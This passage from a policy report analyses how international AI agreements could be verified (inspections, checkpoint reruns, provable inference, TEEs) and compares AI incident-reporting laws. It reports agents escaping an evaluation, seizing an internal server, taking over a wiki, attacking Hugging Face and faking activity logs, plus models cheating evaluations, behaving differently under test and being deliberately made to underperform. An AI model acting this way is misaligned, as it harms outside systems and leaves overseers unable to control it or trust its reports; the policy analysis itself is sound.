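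Partial improvements in transparency can make things worse. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent, and each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Neither firm can be sure that the other would ever stop. If monitoring is very slow, racing forever can be an equilibrium, because a firm would learn of its rival's stop too late to stop in response. With faster monitoring, each firm loses less by waiting to see the other stop first. When trust is moderate, this can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, which returns only once monitoring is fast enough. This is a reason to have monitoring fully working before any limits take effect.

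### Does strong security make rivals more suspicious?

Spies and satellites have often provided the monitoring that agreements need, so there is an argument against protecting AI models too well. If a rival can't break in, it can't see how strong the newest model is and may assume the worst. Suppose two states are equally advanced, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If falling behind would be a catastrophe, each will speed up, notice the other doing the same, and speed up again. If each could steal the other's model, both would learn that they were level.

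This is a real concern, but theft is a bad way to deal with it. A spy who counts warheads gains only information, but a spy who copies model weights also gains a model that can help build the next one. The leader then has less time to work on safety or negotiate before its rival catches up. The prospect of theft might discourage racing, as some people argue, because the winner couldn't keep its lead, but it might also push a leader to use its lead quickly. Theft also narrows the gap between rivals and lets the thief see how small it is, which is the dangerous combination in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model when small leads are decisive.

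A company can also protect its weights while leaving large data centers, power lines and some chip purchases visible to outsiders. Better security harms an agreement mainly when it removes evidence that the agreement relied on, and the parties can then replace that evidence with agreed access. They can also continue their own intelligence work. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), states would keep gathering intelligence and use it to supplement and test the official monitoring.

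An agreement could let a rival, or an evaluator it trusts, send questions to a developer's best model without receiving the weights. But the rival would struggle to confirm that it was seeing the best model, because the developer could show an older one or deliberately make its best one perform badly. Checking released products wouldn't solve this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that anyone who examined only those would miss violations that never become public, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates secret internal models as harder to monitor than deployed ones.

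An evaluator inside the company could compare the model presented for evaluation with the ones the staff use every day, and look for unexplained gaps in the company's accounts of its computing power. Neither check would find a model trained on undeclared chips. Theft has the same limitation, because stealing one model doesn't prove there isn't a better one on another network. For most purposes, agreed access is therefore likely to provide better evidence than theft, and it reveals much less.

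### What the models leave out

Most of these models have only two parties. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another such model, lists this as a limitation, since companies and smaller states may also be in the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 42% to 67% when enmity is 1, μ is 2 and all capabilities are public. More parties also make access harder to arrange, because each new recipient could leak information, and a deal is worth less to its members if someone outside it can keep racing.

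The models also leave out domestic politics, because they treat each state or company as a single decision-maker. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opposition to arms control comes mostly from the tradeoff, since hawks object to deals that nobody can monitor well enough. But their own account of the missile treaty suggests another motive, because Soviet leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections largely to hide bureaucratic waste and incompetence. An executive might similarly refuse access that would be personally embarrassing but wouldn't harm the company. When someone objects to access on security grounds, a drafter should ask who could use the information and what they could do with it.

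Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring never produces a false alarm. They say a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their conclusions much, but it can matter when the margin is thin. In the worked example with exposure at 40p², suppose an honest state has a probability f of being wrongly accused and losing 30. This reduces the benefit of honesty, so the required probability of detection rises to 0.25 + 0.75f. The honest state also has an expected loss of 30f. At f = 0.05, the losses from exposure and false alarms total about 4.8, still less than the 6 the deal is worth. At f = 0.10, they total about 7.2, and the deal fails. Ambiguous evidence, like some of what METR saw at Anthropic, could easily produce errors at that rate. One remedy is to investigate an alarm before punishing anyone, though this takes time.

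An agreement is hardest to maintain when cheating could bring a gain so large that nobody could punish the cheater afterwards. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that gains a decisive strategic advantage from AI and then chooses whether to use it to violate a rival's sovereignty. The game ends with that choice, and only the state itself knows whether it would want to violate the rival's sovereignty. Inspectors can't learn its future intentions by counting its chips.

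Coe and Vaynman's result that perfect, harmless monitoring always permits a deal may not help much here. It assumes that the monitoring state can respond to cheating as well as it could have without a deal. A state that has paused its own frontier training may need months to restart, and by then the cheater may have finished. The cheater would then never face the penalty of 30 in the worked example, and would gain by cheating at any probability of detection below 1. Parties to an agreement about such projects would therefore need the power to shut down a training run, and information early enough to use that power.

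## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

In the worked example above, a deal became possible only when a new method revealed half as much information for the same chance of detection. Researchers have proposed several such methods for AI, which the table lists by how much access the inspected state must grant.

| Method | What it can show | What it exposes | Ready in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
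| Satellites and spying | Where large sites are | Nothing the owner agreed to reveal | Yes |
| Declarations | How many chips the owner admits to, and where | Locations and total capacity | Yes |
| Inspections on site | Whether the declared chips are there | Layout, equipment, physical security | Yes, if the host agrees |
| Devices attached to hardware | Whether chips behave as their owner says | From power use up to all traffic between chips | Mostly unbuilt or untested |
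| Sealed computing | Whether a record or model passes an agreed test | Ideally, only the answer | Designs and prototypes |

### Satellites, spies and declarations

Satellite images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but they miss small sites and can't show what the chips inside compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which proposes six largely independent layers of verification, treats satellite images only as a supplement. It counts intelligence work (agents, hacking and intercepted signals) as a full layer, though one of unclear effectiveness. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful, because a state can't reliably learn the details of another's computations without its cooperation. Accusations based on an agent's word are also hard to prove, because the accusing state can't show anyone else the evidence without endangering the agent.

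A declaration lists a state's chips and data centers, and perhaps the work they do. The simplest way to cheat is to leave something out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that thinks building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, because few companies can make advanced chips, which makes sales easier to follow.

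A chip could also help confirm its location by answering timed messages from several servers. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a message and its answer make the round trip within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. The owner can delay an answer but can't speed it up. However, an owner who extracts the chip's secret identifying key can answer from a different machine. MIRI warns that current chips can't stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this.

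Declarations of work are harder to check than declarations of chips. Dean and Larsen admit that a determined company could cheat the basic version of their workload database. They think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If 6% of the chips at the 100,000-chip site described earlier were doing misreported work, those chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about 48 days.

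### Letting inspectors in

Inspectors on site can count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. MIRI thinks this could start almost immediately, perhaps on terms like those of the START nuclear treaties. But a rack of chips looks the same whatever it is computing, so a state could train a forbidden model while inspectors are present. Inspectors would also see how the machines are connected, which may reveal something about how the owner trains its models.

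The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory, but the host can limit what inspectors see. Under the rules on managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present. It may also have inspectors pick some buildings at random instead of opening all of them. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance another way.

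Most of this would carry over to a data center. The host could cover screens and cabling, and the inspectors could choose racks at random. But no member demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century, so the evidence that managed access works comes from practice exercises, not real disputes. Delay would also be a problem, because the host can keep inspectors off the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Traces of a chemical weapon are hard to remove in that time, but the host could erase a data center's files in minutes. Inspectors therefore need a way to preserve the records before they arrive.

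### Devices that watch the hardware

An inspector could instead leave instruments in the data center. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips, and an analog sensor measures a physical quantity such as power use. These instruments could help detect large training runs, which are fairly distinctive because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results. An agreement could also cap the bandwidth between groups of chips, which would make large runs difficult to carry out.

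A power meter exposes little but is poor at telling similar jobs apart. A network tap provides far better evidence, but the traffic it copies may include the model itself. Both sides would therefore have to vet the tap, and its analysis would have to stay confidential.

A cheater could disguise training as permitted work or split it among many small sites. Inspectors also have to know how much computing the declared work should need, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an unsolved research problem. If they believe a job needs 100,000 chips when it needs only 90,000, the owner can secretly use the other 10,000.

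Security features built into the chips could eventually allow compliance checks with smaller margins of error. But the inspected state would have to trust whoever designed the chips, and many states would suspect a rival's chips of containing a backdoor. Existing chips may also be too insecure, so the parties might need to replace them.

### A full check, step by step

Sealed computing lets an inspector learn the result of a calculation without seeing what went into it. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have verified, together with narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centers. MIRI suggests rerunning part of a state's logged work on hardware that both sides trust.

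Suppose the 100,000-chip site declares a training run of 10^26 operations, which takes about 29 days. These numbers are illustrative. One version of the check would go as follows:

1. The developer saves a snapshot of the model every 42 minutes, with the code, data and settings that produce the next snapshot. This divides the run into 1,000 segments.
2. It computes a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of every snapshot and its inputs, and gives these to the inspector. A hash is a short string that anyone can recompute from the original file. In practice nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash or find another file with the same one, so the developer can't alter the record later.
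3. The two sides draw segments at random. Each commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither can steer the draw.
4. The developer sends the drawn segments to the trusted cluster, which recomputes the hashes to confirm that these are the original files.
5. The cluster reruns each segment from its opening snapshot and compares the result with the closing one.
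6. The inspector receives "match" or "no match", and the cluster erases the files.

If each segment has a chance r of being drawn and b segments are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 - (1 - r)^b

| Share rerun | 1 false segment | 10 false segments | 50 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |

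The chance of detecting a single false segment equals the share of segments rerun. That matters if one segment is enough to do harm, for example by training the model on secret data. Cheating that spans more segments is much easier to catch. The payoffs in the earlier example required a detection probability of 0.25. If 5% of segments are rerun, the probability passes that level once six segments are false, which is about four hours of the run.

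Rerunning 5% of the work as it happens takes a cluster of about 5,000 similar chips. The cluster needs about 14 hours per segment, which is within the 2.9-day deadline calculated earlier.

Shorter segments reduce how much of the run the cluster must repeat to check it. If a developer falsifies 1% of a run divided into 1,000 segments, ten are false, and the cluster must rerun 37% of the run to have a 99% chance of catching one. With 100,000 segments, 1,000 are false, and rerunning 0.46% is enough. But shorter segments require more storage because there are more snapshots. At 12 bytes per parameter, each snapshot of a trillion-parameter model takes up 12 terabytes, so 100,000 of them would fill 1.2 million terabytes unless the parties often picked segments at random to check and deleted the other snapshots.

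Honest segments can also fail to match. Computers round numbers, and rounding errors depend on the software and the order of the sums. The parties must either use exactly reproducible arithmetic, which may be slower, or accept small differences, which gives a cheater some room to hide changes. If each honest segment has a 0.1% chance of failing, 50 reruns produce at least one false alarm about 5% of the time. At 0.2% the figure is nearly 10%, which was enough to destroy the deal in the earlier example if a false alarm led straight to punishment.

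A match shows that the recorded computation produces the recorded result. It doesn't show that the computation was allowed, although the cluster could also run agreed tests on the code and data. It also doesn't show that the site's other chips were idle, so the inspector still has to account for the total computing used. Detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns is an open problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

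The cluster is a risk because it holds the secrets the arrangement is meant to protect. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that a network cable's bandwidth physically limits leaks, even if other security fails. A one-megabit-per-second line would take about 93 days to leak a terabyte of weights, but under a second to leak 100 kilobytes of training code. Slow cables therefore protect weights much better than algorithmic secrets, so the cluster should output only the agreed answer, in a fixed format.

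### Neutrons and the missing signature

The INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, also used a test with a narrow answer. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, a longer-range missile with a similar first stage. Both traveled in closed canisters, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Because the plutonium in warheads gives off neutrons, inspectors could tell which missile was inside without opening the canister. They measured the neutrons outside it and compared the result with earlier reference measurements.

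One objection is that a model's behavior has no such physical signature. A dangerous model and a safe one can have the same size, run on the same chips and draw the same power. Their weights differ, but nobody can reliably tell from the weights how a model will behave.

An agreement can regulate things that leave physical traces, such as the number of chips and the scale of training. This works for limits on computing power but not for rules about behavior.

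Digital files can have better identifiers than missiles do, because a hash distinguishes one exact set of model weights from every other. Evaluators could test a model inside a sealed facility, disclose only whether it passed, and later use the hash to confirm that the developer has deployed the same weights. The test could run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a chip meant to keep out even the machine's owner.

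This identifies the model, but someone still has to measure its behavior. A warhead emits neutrons whether or not anyone is measuring them, while a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and its score may depend on the prompts and tools it gets. MIRI says AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Testing in a sealed facility protects confidentiality without improving a bad test. The objection therefore remains a serious one for rules about behavior.

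### Proving which model answered

Checking that the model in use is the one that was tested is the part closest to working. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop about AI verification, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype the company built with academic and industry collaborators. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs, here the model's weights.

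The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights. When it answers a request, it can produce a proof that the committed model generated the reply, and anyone with the commitment can check the proof on an ordinary processor. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists the uses Anthropic suggests, which include helping regulators enforce the use of approved models and confirm that hardware is answering requests, not training.

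The costs are high. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| GPU time, compared with answering normally | About 72 times as much; 94 times at the heaviest load |
| Speed on one H100 chip | About 110 tokens (pieces of text) a second |
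| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check that proof | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Time to commit to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per 16 million or so requests |

A regulator could reduce the computation needed by requiring proofs only for replies chosen at random after the company has sent them. If a company secretly used another model for 1% of replies, 459 proofs would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of those replies. That many proofs would add about 3% to the GPU time of a service with a million similar replies a day, but would more than quadruple it for an internal model with 10,000.

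That calculation assumes that honest replies always pass. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a rival system, lists several limits of FlashProve. FlashProve works on windows of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only one token per proof. It doesn't check the random sampling that chatbots normally use to vary their replies. It also replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. On two sets of text, the whole-number version chose a different next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions.

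If an honest company served the ordinary 16-bit model, roughly 31 to 43 of the 459 checks would therefore fail on similar text. A company that replaced 1% of its replies would add at most about five failures, too few to stand out. The simplest solution is to serve the whole-number version, but customers would then get a slightly different model.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, makes a similar objection and proposes checking random blocks of the model's real arithmetic, allowing for normal rounding. But at Song's default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that threshold to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving about 6.6 times. Song also ran the full tests on a far smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters. Solberg's system covers whole replies, including the random sampling, and takes 41 to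 50 times as long as normal computation. It doesn't hide the weights, though, and Solberg calculates that they would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so for now it suits models whose weights are already public.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) require much less computation than cryptographic proofs. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which a TEE reduced replies per second by 2.9% under heavy use and 15.4% with one request at a time. But users have to trust the chip company's keys and software, and MIRI doubts that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. A regulator might reasonably accept that risk within one country, but rival states may decide that checking a small sample of replies is worth the extra computation of cryptographic proofs.

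FlashProve also requires some trust. Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

Even a perfect proof would cover only the replies that a regulator knew about. Song describes the guarantee in *FlashProve-Next* as one about "possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what." A company could prove every reply it sends to customers and still train a forbidden model on other chips. Provable inference is therefore useful for an agreement that limits training only when combined with a complete count of computing power. Nobody has yet proved a whole frontier training run this way, and an overhead close to FlashProve's would make it too expensive for anyone to do so.

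### How soon the tools could be ready

Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 what states could verify at once and after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | At once | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
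| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Their positive answer for data centers is therefore more impressive, but it depends on five years of work, which could be too long given how fast AI is advancing.

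*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious and gives no date. It judges that a determined state could probably get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. The paper has a narrower scope than Harack and colleagues' work, since it considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

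MIRI estimates that inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately. The "no" for data centers in the table refers to checking what the chips compute, which needs tools that don't exist yet. MIRI favors building chips that can run models but can't train them, which would reduce the need to watch each computation. Harack and colleagues instead favor adding verification hardware to data centers, which would let states keep using their chips for training under agreed rules.

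Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Harack report and the six-layer proposal, and Aaron Scher worked on both the Harack report and MIRI's study. The agreement among these three bodies of work that verification is achievable is therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

Later assessments are mixed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of trained models. It found that 15 already had a basis in commercial technology, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. So a tool that works well for a national regulator may be of little use in a treaty between rivals.

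David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that the technical tools for verifying AI workloads aren't ready. If states agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers turn back on and serve customers during the pause, which would greatly reduce the cost of an agreement.

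In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against relying only on methods that confirm chips are running permitted models. Such methods are probably easier to build, and they could support a global pause on training. Checking training is harder but would let some training continue within agreed limits. If states develop only the easier tools, they may have to choose between a total ban on training and limits they can't verify. Each state would give up more under a ban than under limits, so some might stay in an agreement that limits training but leave one that bans it.

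## Reports to governments and alerts between companies

Until better verification tools are ready, governments will learn most of what they know about frontier models from the developers' own reports. New laws now require some of those reports. An early test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. California officials concluded that their law didn't require OpenAI to report the incident.

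### Four reporting duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, and the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are state laws. The EU AI Act applies across the European Union, and developers of general-purpose models can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is still a bill, H.R. 9925, which went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it passes, it will override state laws on incident reporting, according to BillTrack50.

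| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In committee |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Over 10^25, plus others the Commission names | Over 10^26 |
| Trigger | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophe; dangerous deception | Same | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | As in SB 53, but stolen weights and loss of control count without injury |
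| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general who opt in |
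| Published | Anonymized yearly totals from 2027 | Same, from 2028 | No routine publication of incident reports | Anonymized yearly totals from 2028 |
| Trade secrets | Incident reports exempt from public-records law; developers may redact what they publish | Same | Officials must keep them confidential | Developers may redact, but must send Commerce the full text |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

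The threshold of 10^26 operations may already be too high, since by Kaplan's account most of 2026's Claude models fell below it. If one of those models caused an incident, its developer might owe no report under any of the three American texts. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder to fix, because officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though more efficient training calls for a lower one. The office of one sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), presents this limit as a way to keep the law aimed at dangerous developers. A simpler rule would cover every model that a frontier developer trains or tests, whatever its size, though it would produce some reports about harmless models.

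For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum fine is about $1 million per violation, while the European maximum is $300 million. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $1 million a day would take 300 days to reach the European maximum. Under both state laws, every frontier developer must report incidents, but the state can fine only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

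The American reports need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions that such a report would leave open about the Hugging Face attack, including how hard it was to escape the test environment and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. New York's office could require more by regulation, and so could the Under Secretary under the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no similar power.

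Anonymized incident totals won't give the public much information. Readers could often guess which company had an incident because so few train frontier models, and a total wouldn't help another developer find the same flaw in its own systems.

### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't count

Under SB 53, any of these is a "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
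- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

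New York uses the same definition, and Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois does too. Most of the definition requires "death or bodily injury", so it didn't cover the attack, which hurt nobody. Only the part on deception could apply, and it requires all of its conditions to be met at once.

Days after the attack, Arnold and Llerena wrote that it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to finish the task. The evidence for deception is now stronger. Mission Local reports that METR later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. The attack caused limited damage, and a lawyer could argue that it fell far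 short of an event that kills 50 people.

California's officials agreed that the law didn't cover the attack. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) also say in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that it didn't trigger mandatory reporting, which they blame on the narrow definition. Legislators had chosen to make it narrow. An analysis for the California State Assembly records amendments that limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". The agency defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

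That is a fair concern, but a somewhat wider definition would still exclude most incidents. OpenAI itself has asked California to require monitoring for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A drafter could use the same words to define what must be reported. The table shows whether that wording and some alternatives would cover the July attack and two other incidents: the takeover of a German wiki in May, and the agents' seizure of an internal OpenAI server, which the company discovered on July 5.

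| Trigger | Internal server | German wiki | Hugging Face | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's definition | No | No | No, according to the state | Very few |
| Loss of control, with no injury needed (FRONTIER Act) | Arguable | Arguable | Probably | Depends on what "control" means |
| Bypassing a third party's security and compromising its confidential information | No | Probably not | Yes | Few |
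| Entering or altering an outside system without its owner's permission | No | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Getting past any control meant to contain the model | Yes | Probably | Yes | Many |

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently want to cover such attacks. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Erin Houchin cited the July breakout as the kind of incident that shouldn't be kept secret. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could argue that it had kept control because it was able to shut the agents down.

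OpenAI's wording would cover the July attack, in which agents downloaded private code, but probably not the wiki takeover. Anyone can read a public wiki, so agents can take one over without compromising confidential information.

If developers had to report every escape, they would file a great many reports. METR, quoted by Arnold and Llerena, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a week and an agent gets past some control in one of every 10,000. That makes 100 reports a week. If each takes an official two days to review, the agency needs 40 full-time reviewers for that developer alone. If agents enter an outside system in only one of every 10 million tasks, a duty to report only those cases would produce about one report every ten weeks. These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones,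 but the difference in scale is probably realistic.

A sensible rule would require a prompt report whenever a frontier model enters, alters or takes data from a computer system without the system owner's permission, even if no one was hurt or it happened during a test. Security tests that the owner had agreed to wouldn't count. The rule wouldn't depend on what the agents intended or how much the event raised the risk of a catastrophe, which are hard to judge in the first few days.

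Developers could report escapes that stay inside the company as quarterly totals, and file a full report only if they have to take a system offline. The server that OpenAI shut down on July 5 would have required a full report. But this rule would give developers a small reason to leave a compromised system running. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest requiring brief reports for a wide range of incidents and more burdensome reports for only a few.

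### When the clock starts

OpenAI's technical report on the attack gives enough dates to test the deadlines, assuming that the law had covered these events.

| What OpenAI had found | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| July 5: agents had taken over an internal server | July 8, three days before agents broke into Hugging Face | July 20, a week after the break-in ended |
| July 20: its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | July 23 | August 4 |

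OpenAI told the public about the attack on July 21, so neither deadline would have sped up that disclosure. The deadline matters more for the earlier warning. Under a 72-hour deadline, a regulator would have known about the server before the break-in. It might not have acted, since OpenAI's own staff had investigated an alert on June 27 and decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

How a law defines the start of the reporting period can matter as much as the number of days it allows. In California, the period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company could argue for weeks that it was still investigating. In New York and under the FRONTIER Act, it is enough that the developer has learned facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Arnold and Llerena suggest that if a quick report would interfere with repairs, the developer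 could send a simple notice first and the details later.

A reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity. All three American texts let the public, including victims, report incidents, but they don't require officials to review those reports. A drafter could require review of reports from owners of affected systems. Developers should also have a duty to monitor their models, since otherwise companies that monitor less will have fewer incidents to report.

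### Powers to compel

Investigators also need a way to get information that no reporting duty covers. After the July attack, members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local. The company let outside researchers investigate, but on terms it had agreed to in advance. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has used its existing subpoena power to seek information from AI companies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported in October that the agency was investigating possible violations by both companies. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic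 executives, and that Anthropic thought the investigation might bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw such a demand, but if it still refuses to comply, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce it. This makes the demand much stronger than a letter from a member of Congress. But the FTC's authority here concerns unfair or deceptive business practices, so it is easiest to use against a company that broke a public promise about safety. Companies may respond by promising less. The authority also works slowly and mostly after the event.

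The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers designed for this purpose. The Commission can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself, with access to its source code if necessary, and fine a company that refuses. But the Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, and an internal prototype did most of the hacking in July, so lawyers could dispute whether the Act covered it.

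### What officials could do with the information

A government that receives developers' secrets could also misuse them. Officials could pass one company's methods to a favored rival, leak details of an incident to punish a critic, or suppress a bad test result. They could also keep a software flaw secret so that their spies can exploit it.

The worry in Washington centers on the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as the Commerce Department's testing center is now called. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials, who would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited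 two unnamed former officials in reporting that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The center was already weak. It has no permanent leader, its $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has stopped publishing its research. At $250,000 a person, that budget would pay for only the 40 reviewers in the earlier example. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

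Both could happen. Neither story reports that anyone changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to tell because the center no longer publishes. The informality is also a problem, because no public rule sets what the White House may ask for or what staff may refuse. Developers give the center access mostly by voluntary agreement, so a developer that expects its test results to be used politically can start holding things back.

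The FRONTIER Act wouldn't remove this danger, because the Commerce Department would hold companies' secrets and also have power over their business. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who receives the reports and, according to BillTrack50, could also issue emergency orders to suspend a model.

One safeguard is split custody, in which the developer encrypts the sensitive part of a report and divides the key among several offices so that none can open that part alone. Suppose each office has a 5% chance of misusing a report and a 10% chance of being unavailable in an emergency, and that these chances are independent.

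| Arrangement | Chance of misuse | Chance that nobody can open it in time |
|---|---|---|
| One office holds the key | 5% | 10% |
| Two offices, both needed | 0.25% | 19% |
| Three offices, any two needed | 0.7% | 2.8% |

Splitting the key among three offices looks clearly better, but only if the offices are independent. If one president can dismiss the heads of all three, the chance of misuse could return to about 5%. A technical agency, a court and an official who answers to the legislature would be a safer combination. Splitting the key also gives no protection once the offices have opened the file, because anyone who reads it can remember or copy it.

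Another safeguard is to limit what officials may do with a report. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act restrict some reports to staff who need to know the information, but that rule doesn't limit how those staff use it. A stricter law could bar officials from using reports in procurement, trade negotiations or unrelated investigations, and require a log of everyone who opened each file. Limits on use are hard to enforce, because an official can act on a secret without mentioning it. They can also block legitimate uses, such as a fraud investigation based on evidence in a safety report.

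Reports to legislatures make it harder for the executive to hide information. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to a House committee in June. A similar fixed duty would have helped when CAISSI stopped publishing. Congress started asking why in August, but a missed legal deadline would have given it more to act on than an unexplained silence. However, legislators also leak, and they may use an incident against the other party.

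The FRONTIER Act would also let state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue. They would be a useful check on a federal office that ignored a report. But if 20 of them opted in and each had a 1% chance of leaking a given report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Some attorneys general could instead receive a summary without technical details.

### Alerts between companies

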